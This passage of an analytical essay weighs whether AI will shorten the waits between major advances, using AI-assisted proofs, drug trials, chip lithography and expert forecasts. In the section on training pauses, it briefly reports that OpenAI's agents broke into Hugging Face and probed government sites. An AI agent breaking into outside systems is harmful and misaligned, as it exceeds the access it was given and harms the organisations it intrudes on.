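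Clay's wording allows the outside force, but many mathematicians also want to know what happens without one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a paper claiming that the fluid can also break down without an outside force. They have not yet released numerical data that others need to check a key step, so this second claim remains unverified.

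The two had also published AI-assisted results on related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement in September. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts they had kept in Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI denied that it had. If their work had helped, the 88 hours would be only part of the time the solution took.

On the same day in November, Alpöge made an even larger claim, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began serious work on it with Claude on 6 October and had the breakthrough 40 days later, on 15 November. He set the direction, and Claude supplied important ideas for combining existing methods, including some that Alpöge did not fully understand.

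He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing, for example if someone has typed in an easier statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, describe four checks. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof, one of them in about three minutes. The communities certified the proof a day after its release.

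Formal checking used to add a long delay after a proof was announced. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack spheres, but he and his colleagues did not complete a fully checkable version until 2014. The equivalent step for Navier–Stokes took 17 hours.

Understanding the proofs may take much longer. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics around his argument. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved as of 22 November.

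The economist Filipe Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could use the result at once, because many published theorems already assume the hypothesis. They couldn't use the method of proof until someone explained it, and only the method could count as a major advance. AI systems might be able to reuse the method sooner, so the wait for an explanation might delay only people.

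These two cases are among many. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI published the manuscripts in October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Premise 3 of the long-interval argument now looks wrong for problems that people have already stated precisely, because some that had been open for decades were solved after days or weeks of work with AI.

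### Proofs, questions and new fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an essay from August 2026, Toby Ord says that the most important work in the history of mathematics was the discovery of new fields. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and most routine algebra in the last 40 years, and are now taking over proof. The harder work of choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields remains.

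Ord argues that mathematics has too many possible questions to work through one by one. A single line of a journal page could hold more different mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that proved one true statement every microsecond would not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out, unless it could pick out the interesting ones directly. Human mathematicians can do this, but Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can.

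He adds that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem except one bit, the answer. This is a good reason to value questions, but it measures the length of a statement rather than the work needed to settle it. Riemann, for example, could state his hypothesis in a sentence, but answering it took 167 years.

The stronger part of Ord's case is how late new fields of mathematics appeared. The ancient Greeks could have invented probability theory, but mathematicians developed it only in the seventeenth century. Someone could have explained the main ideas behind curved, higher-dimensional and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand, yet mathematicians took another two thousand years to find them. Ord thinks mathematicians prove most of a new field's deep and approachable theorems within a few decades, and that progress then depends on opening another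 field.

Those intervals are much longer than the long-interval argument requires, and they lasted so long almost entirely because nobody had the idea. There was nothing physical to wait for, so they could shrink enormously if AI learned to have such ideas. The results since August don't show that it has, because Riemann and Clay had already posed the questions and both solutions are proofs or counterexamples within existing fields.

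Patel accepts Ord's distinction but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new way of training produces a better model, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Working through thousands of well-defined problems would therefore be far more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians. Patel also draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point. AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask deep questions, so lacking that ability may not hold it back much.

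Patel is probably right that AI researchers already know many of the questions. Learning from less data and continuing to learn after training are familiar goals that can be stated without inventing a new field. His comparison is weaker for checking answers. A computer can check a finished proof in minutes, even one with 17 million lines, but checking a new AI model design may require a very large training run. The agents in Kirgis's study also had well-defined questions, but they did badly when they had to judge their own progress without a score.

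### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI can do for algorithms what it has done for proofs, public records for algorithms should have started to be broken more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for such changes in many series of discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. It finds a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

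In cybersecurity, the number of flaws being reported has risen sharply. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June, about eight times the earlier rate. Reported flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 in a year to 39 in seven months, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of more serious flaws generally rose less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited also rose much more slowly, although such attacks may come months or years after a flaw is discovered.

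Up to August, the evidence for an acceleration in mathematics was weaker than the headlines suggested. Between 2019 and 2025, 13 of the 100 open problems on Ben Green's list were solved, just under two a year. Mathematicians and AI systems then solved three more, one of them only in part, in about eight months. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in eight. Solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős also increased, but the increase began in 2024, before AI was solving many of them, and METR has no good explanation for it. The autumn proofs came after the note and make an acceleration in mathematics much more likely.

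Counting papers would exaggerate the acceleration in mathematics. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main online archive roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from the same archive across several subjects and found that they did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer. Output per author had grown since late 2022, but mostly because more authors shared each paper.

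METR followed seven records in algorithms. One is the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which gains about 50 points a year on a standard rating scale when run on the same machine. Another is the theoretical limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices, which has barely moved since 1990. AI contributed to two of the seven. In one of these, a competition to train a small image-recognition system as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which was a good result but not an unusually large step by historical standards.

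METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling, because AI systems had done well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent more money looking for security flaws, or AI may be better at finding them. The companies with the best systems may also keep improvements in AI algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, public records understate progress in the field that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Patel's prediction that AI research will follow mathematics has little direct support from outside these companies, and that will remain so until they publish more.

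### Discovery and testing in medicine

Research in biology resembles mathematics in its early stages but becomes much slower later. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that carry out chemical reactions in cells. A research group in Copenhagen disputed the impression that this was quick. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

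On that account, most of the time had passed before Claude contributed. Suppose Claude did in a few days what would have taken the group another year. The discovery would then have taken four years instead of five, making the whole project only a quarter faster. AI might save more time in future projects if researchers used it from the beginning, but they would still have to do the laboratory work themselves, as the beginners in Hong's trial did.

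A discovery about enzymes can be finished once other laboratories confirm it, but a drug then needs years of testing in people. The first phase of clinical trials, which looks for a safe dose in a small group, typically takes about a year and a half. The second phase tests whether the drug seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients, and the third compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands. The second and third phases usually take around two and a half years each, including the gap before the next stage. Regulators need another year or more to review the results, for a total of about eight years.

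If finding a drug and preparing it for trials takes five years, and trials and review take another eight, the whole process takes 13. Cutting the first part to six months would reduce the total to 8.5 years, making the process about one and a half times as fast. Even if the first part were instant, the process would still take eight years.

AI can shorten parts of those eight years by searching medical records for suitable patients, helping to choose hospitals, and drafting the long applications that regulators require. But a trial of whether a treatment prevents cancer from returning within five years needs five years of observation, unless doctors can rely on an earlier sign such as a change in the blood. AI might find such signs, but researchers need results from completed long trials to confirm that the signs predict what happens to patients.

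Better predictions could also shorten the time between successful drugs without shortening any trial. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, and the average time between successes would halve. This would help most when companies can test drugs side by side, and least when each advance depends on the results of the one before.

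COVID-19 vaccines show how far people can compress testing when they want to. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Design took so little of this time that faster thinking would have saved almost none. Governments saved years by paying companies to overlap the stages and to manufacture doses before the results were in. The disease was also spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare, which would not happen with a slow or rare disease.

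### Thirty years to print a chip

The most advanced chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took about 33 years to go from the first projected images to mass production. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer details. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the method before it. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with it in the mid-1980s. Samsung began mass production with it in 2018, and TSMC in 2019.

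The basic idea was therefore ready at the start, and engineers spent the time making it work. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten reflections, so the source must be very bright. In the method that finally worked, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a glowing plasma.

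The Dutch company ASML delivered prototype machines to research centres in 2006, but for years the light was too weak to print chips at a reasonable speed. Light sources produced around 10 watts in the early 2010s, and ASML did not reach the 250 watts it needed until 2017. Engineers could calculate much of this in advance, but they still had to build each source, run it and find out what broke. They also needed new mirrors, new light-sensitive coatings and near-perfect masks, which carry the pattern of the circuit. A brilliant solution to one of these problems was of little use until the others were solved.

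AI could help with simulations and with choosing which design to build next. The rest of the work depends largely on unrecorded knowledge, which Tom Reed expects to slow automated research. He told Transformer that even if every employee at TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, an AI would need months of those recordings just to begin.

During the 33-year wait, manufacturers kept improving the older method, for instance by printing a single layer in several passes, and chip capacity continued to double about every two years for most of that time. Progress can continue while a major advance takes decades to develop, as long as other advances started earlier and arrive in the meantime. The long-interval argument is therefore weaker than it looks when it relies on counting the development time of one advance as the interval between two.

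### Progress without new chips

Even after a manufacturing method works, expanding production takes years. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. Even in a working factory, a wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once, typically spends about three months in production. If AI designs better chips and then runs on them, each generation therefore takes at least that long.

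Memory and electricity are further limits. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and one of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire memory output for 2026. Making more memory also requires more factories. A very large AI data centre can use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, and connecting such a centre to the grid can take several years. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power would hold Anthropic back within 12 months, but these limits matter more over five or ten years.

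AI can progress without any of this, because better software gets more out of existing chips. METR's note tracks a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. From GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, training became about 700 times faster, or roughly 2.5 times faster each year. People made most of the improvements, and AI's five credited contributions account for a fairly small share.

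AI progress would still slow considerably without growth in chips. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, for a combined gain of about 13.5-fold a year. If computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, progress measured on a logarithmic scale would fall to about two fifths of its former rate. AI would have to make software research about 2.4 times as fast to make up the difference, and the shortage of chips for experiments would make that harder.

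Ord points out that Jones's equation, applied to AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. A singularity that depends on software could therefore begin on existing chips, while one that requires a new way of making chips may take as long as extreme ultraviolet lithography took to develop.

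### Waits that people choose

Companies can also stop work that is technically ready to continue. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI says it began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the same date, so this may well have been the delayed run. If so, the solution came eight days after the hold ended.

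Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Two weeks that hardly matter in an interval of 25 years would be half of an interval that AI had reduced to a month. As thinking gets faster, decisions about safety, permission and acceptance will make up more of the remaining wait, and people can prolong these decisions as much as they like if they can agree on the delay and enforce it.

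| Field | Length of the wait | What took the time | What has become shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated problems in mathematics | About 90 years for Navier–Stokes, 167 for Riemann | Almost entirely thinking | Finding and formally checking proofs, but not official acceptance |
| New fields of mathematics | Sometimes over 2,000 years | Having the idea | No clear evidence of any change |
| AI algorithms | Months to decades | Ideas, experiments, chips and data | Coding and small experiments, with no clear acceleration in public records by August 2026 |
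| New drugs | About 13 years in the example, 8 of them trials and review | Finding a drug, then observing patients | Some discovery and paperwork, but not the time needed to observe patients |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | About 33 years | Building and testing light sources, mirrors and complete machines | No clear evidence that AI has shortened such work |
| A new chip factory | Three to four years | Construction and installing equipment | No clear evidence of any change |
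| Training pauses | Two weeks to several weeks, or until a condition is met | Decisions about safety | Depends on the companies |

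## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

Several groups have asked researchers who build AI systems, and who have seen more of the evidence than almost anyone else, when AI will match or surpass people. The answers range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because the groups asked about different events and partly because the researchers disagree about whether AI can shorten the wait for further major advances.

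### Interviews with 25 researchers

Most surveys ask for a date but not the reasons behind it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is instead based on interviews with 25 people, lasting 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

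Only two researchers clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about whether there are major obstacles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove, which is premise 1 of the long-interval argument.

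Computing power came up as a possible bottleneck in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. Kirgis's agents later failed in much the same way.

One PhD student doubted that current language models could have a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But the student expected that within a year or two AI would find significantly more efficient ways to do the first stage of training. Both views can be true if AI speeds up refinements much more than major advances.

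Company researchers have seen progress up close, and one recalled that earlier objections had "just turned out to be false". But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject a crackpot.

The study cannot show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The interviews also took place before nearly all the results of 2026.

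### What the dates refer to

AI Impacts runs the largest survey, which covers researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading companies.

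For the question about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. This is odd, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a similar gap in the 2023 survey to the time companies need to deploy the technology. But Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe that question as being about when occupations become fully automatable, whether or not anyone automates them. Neither date deserves much weight if wording can move the answer by half a century.

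Attaching a condition to a forecast can also make its date look earlier. Suppose experts give an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date is 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so the unconditional median would be later.

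The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts called LEAP. It sometimes asks them to predict what the panel will later say, which is different from predicting the event itself. A comment below *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute corrected a report that had presented 23 percent as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would later choose rapid progress as the best description. An expert could make that prediction while being certain that rapid progress will not happen.

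Other methods gave earlier dates than the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were in the 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI research itself will be automated. It calls an AI a "superhuman AI researcher" if a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

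A forecaster can therefore consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and AGI in 2050, because AI research is only one occupation. But the definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave chances of 35 to 65 percent that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. This milestone is much closer to the one in AI Impacts' survey, which also includes physical work, but the survey's date is still about 14 years later. Some of this gap is probably real disagreement, and some may exist because the survey's answers are older.

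| Forecast | Made in | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models | Early 2026 | AGI | 2030s |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, assuming no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

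None of these events is a singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth afterwards. He argued that getting better at a task is much easier than getting better at learning. People learn new skills all the time, but raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that came closer to measuring opinion on premise 3, that the intervals will not shorten. Participants estimated the chance that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions.

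### The record of past forecasts

Early forecasts put superhuman AI too soon. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", but 2023 passed without it. Von Foerster's date for an infinite world population has also passed.

These failures show that a plausible mechanism is not enough to date a singularity, but not that the mechanism is wrong or that the wait will be long. If superhuman AI arrives in 2030, the end of the range Vinge expected, his thirty-year forecast will have been seven years too early. Aaronson's guess that human-level AI would take many centuries will have been wrong by far more.

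Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near. Only a singularity, or proof that one is impossible, could refute that forecast before 2100, so the absence of a singularity as of 2026 is weak evidence for it. Shorter-term forecasts are a better test, and most of the recent ones have underestimated AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey, though the proof still awaits formal acceptance.

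Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had given a Millennium-type result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but AI scored 40 percent a year before that date and 94 percent by September 2026. The superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July.

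These errors are not fully independent. Todd thinks he erred largely because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often assumed a rate between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. A forecaster who made that one mistake would underestimate progress on most benchmark questions.

Company leaders, by contrast, expected advances slightly too soon. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks worse, with four misses among five settled forecasts, including Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately selects attention-grabbing predictions and counts an event that arrives a few months late as a miss.

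Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Their record is therefore good evidence that experts underestimate progress on well-defined problems, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate how long it will take to develop AI that can do every job.

### Changes of mind in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast more than most. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he called continual learning the main obstacle. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he thought AI that matches the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

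This change began before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel saying on 15 October, three weeks before the assessment, that AI was "a couple years away" from matching people in every kind of thinking. In his November essay, Patel gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and apparently solved a Millennium problem in 2026.

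Some of his other evidence is weaker. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10 percent of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026, but this does not show how much faster they worked. An Anthropic employee also told him that AI would beat people at AI research within nine months, but would not explain why.

Patel expects automated research to produce about six years' worth of progress, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, in a single year. The pilot study's forecasters gave probabilities of 20 and 8 percent to an acceleration half as large. They answered before the results that persuaded Patel, but he also assumes that results in mathematics will carry over to AI research, which Kirgis's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

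In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, had moved his median date for automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. They considered METR's measure of task length the best single piece of evidence. By August, they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

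METR's report then led to a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, this had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, so either the model or METR's estimate may be badly wrong. They mainly revised the model, although METR's estimate had a wide range.

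They checked the new date by several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the runs of their model that matched METR's figure gave a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods extend the same recent trends, many of them at Anthropic.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly below half. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR and that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

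Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also revised his forecast but remains more sceptical. In an earlier interview, Patel asked him why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone will cause an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

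Kokotajlo agrees that current systems learn inefficiently from data, but he expects this weakness to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Like Davidson, he can therefore accept premise 1 and still reject premise 3. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a powerful feedback loop is too weak to justify that confidence.

Others expect refinements to speed up without a similar speedup in major advances. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will surpass people at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not make models "dramatically different in nature".

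Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the measurements behind many early dates. It argues that from June to October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This weakens the April forecast more than the November one, which depends less on task length.

### Why agreement among experts cannot settle the question

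Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm, and says many of the people raising the alarm belong to a small circle. Their forecasts are not independent. Patel, for example, thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay.

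Suppose ten forecasters all think a superhuman AI researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if METR's estimate is right, and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. If they are 80 percent confident in the estimate, each will forecast a 52 percent chance. If the redacted evidence became public and lowered their confidence to 50 percent, all ten forecasts would fall to 40 percent. Because the forecasts all depend on the same estimate, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond a single forecast.

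Many sceptics also rely on the same evidence as one another, citing the same few major advances in machine learning and the same examples of what current models cannot do. A larger survey reduces sampling error, but not the error that arises when thousands of people misread the same short record.

Two experts can also give the same date for different reasons. One might say 2050 because they think AI needs three more major advances at eight years each. Another might expect just one, which would take people 48 years alone but 24 with AI's help. The first expects no acceleration, while the second expects research to go twice as fast. Researchers could distinguish these views by asking experts how many major advances remain, how long each would take people alone, and how much AI will shorten the wait.
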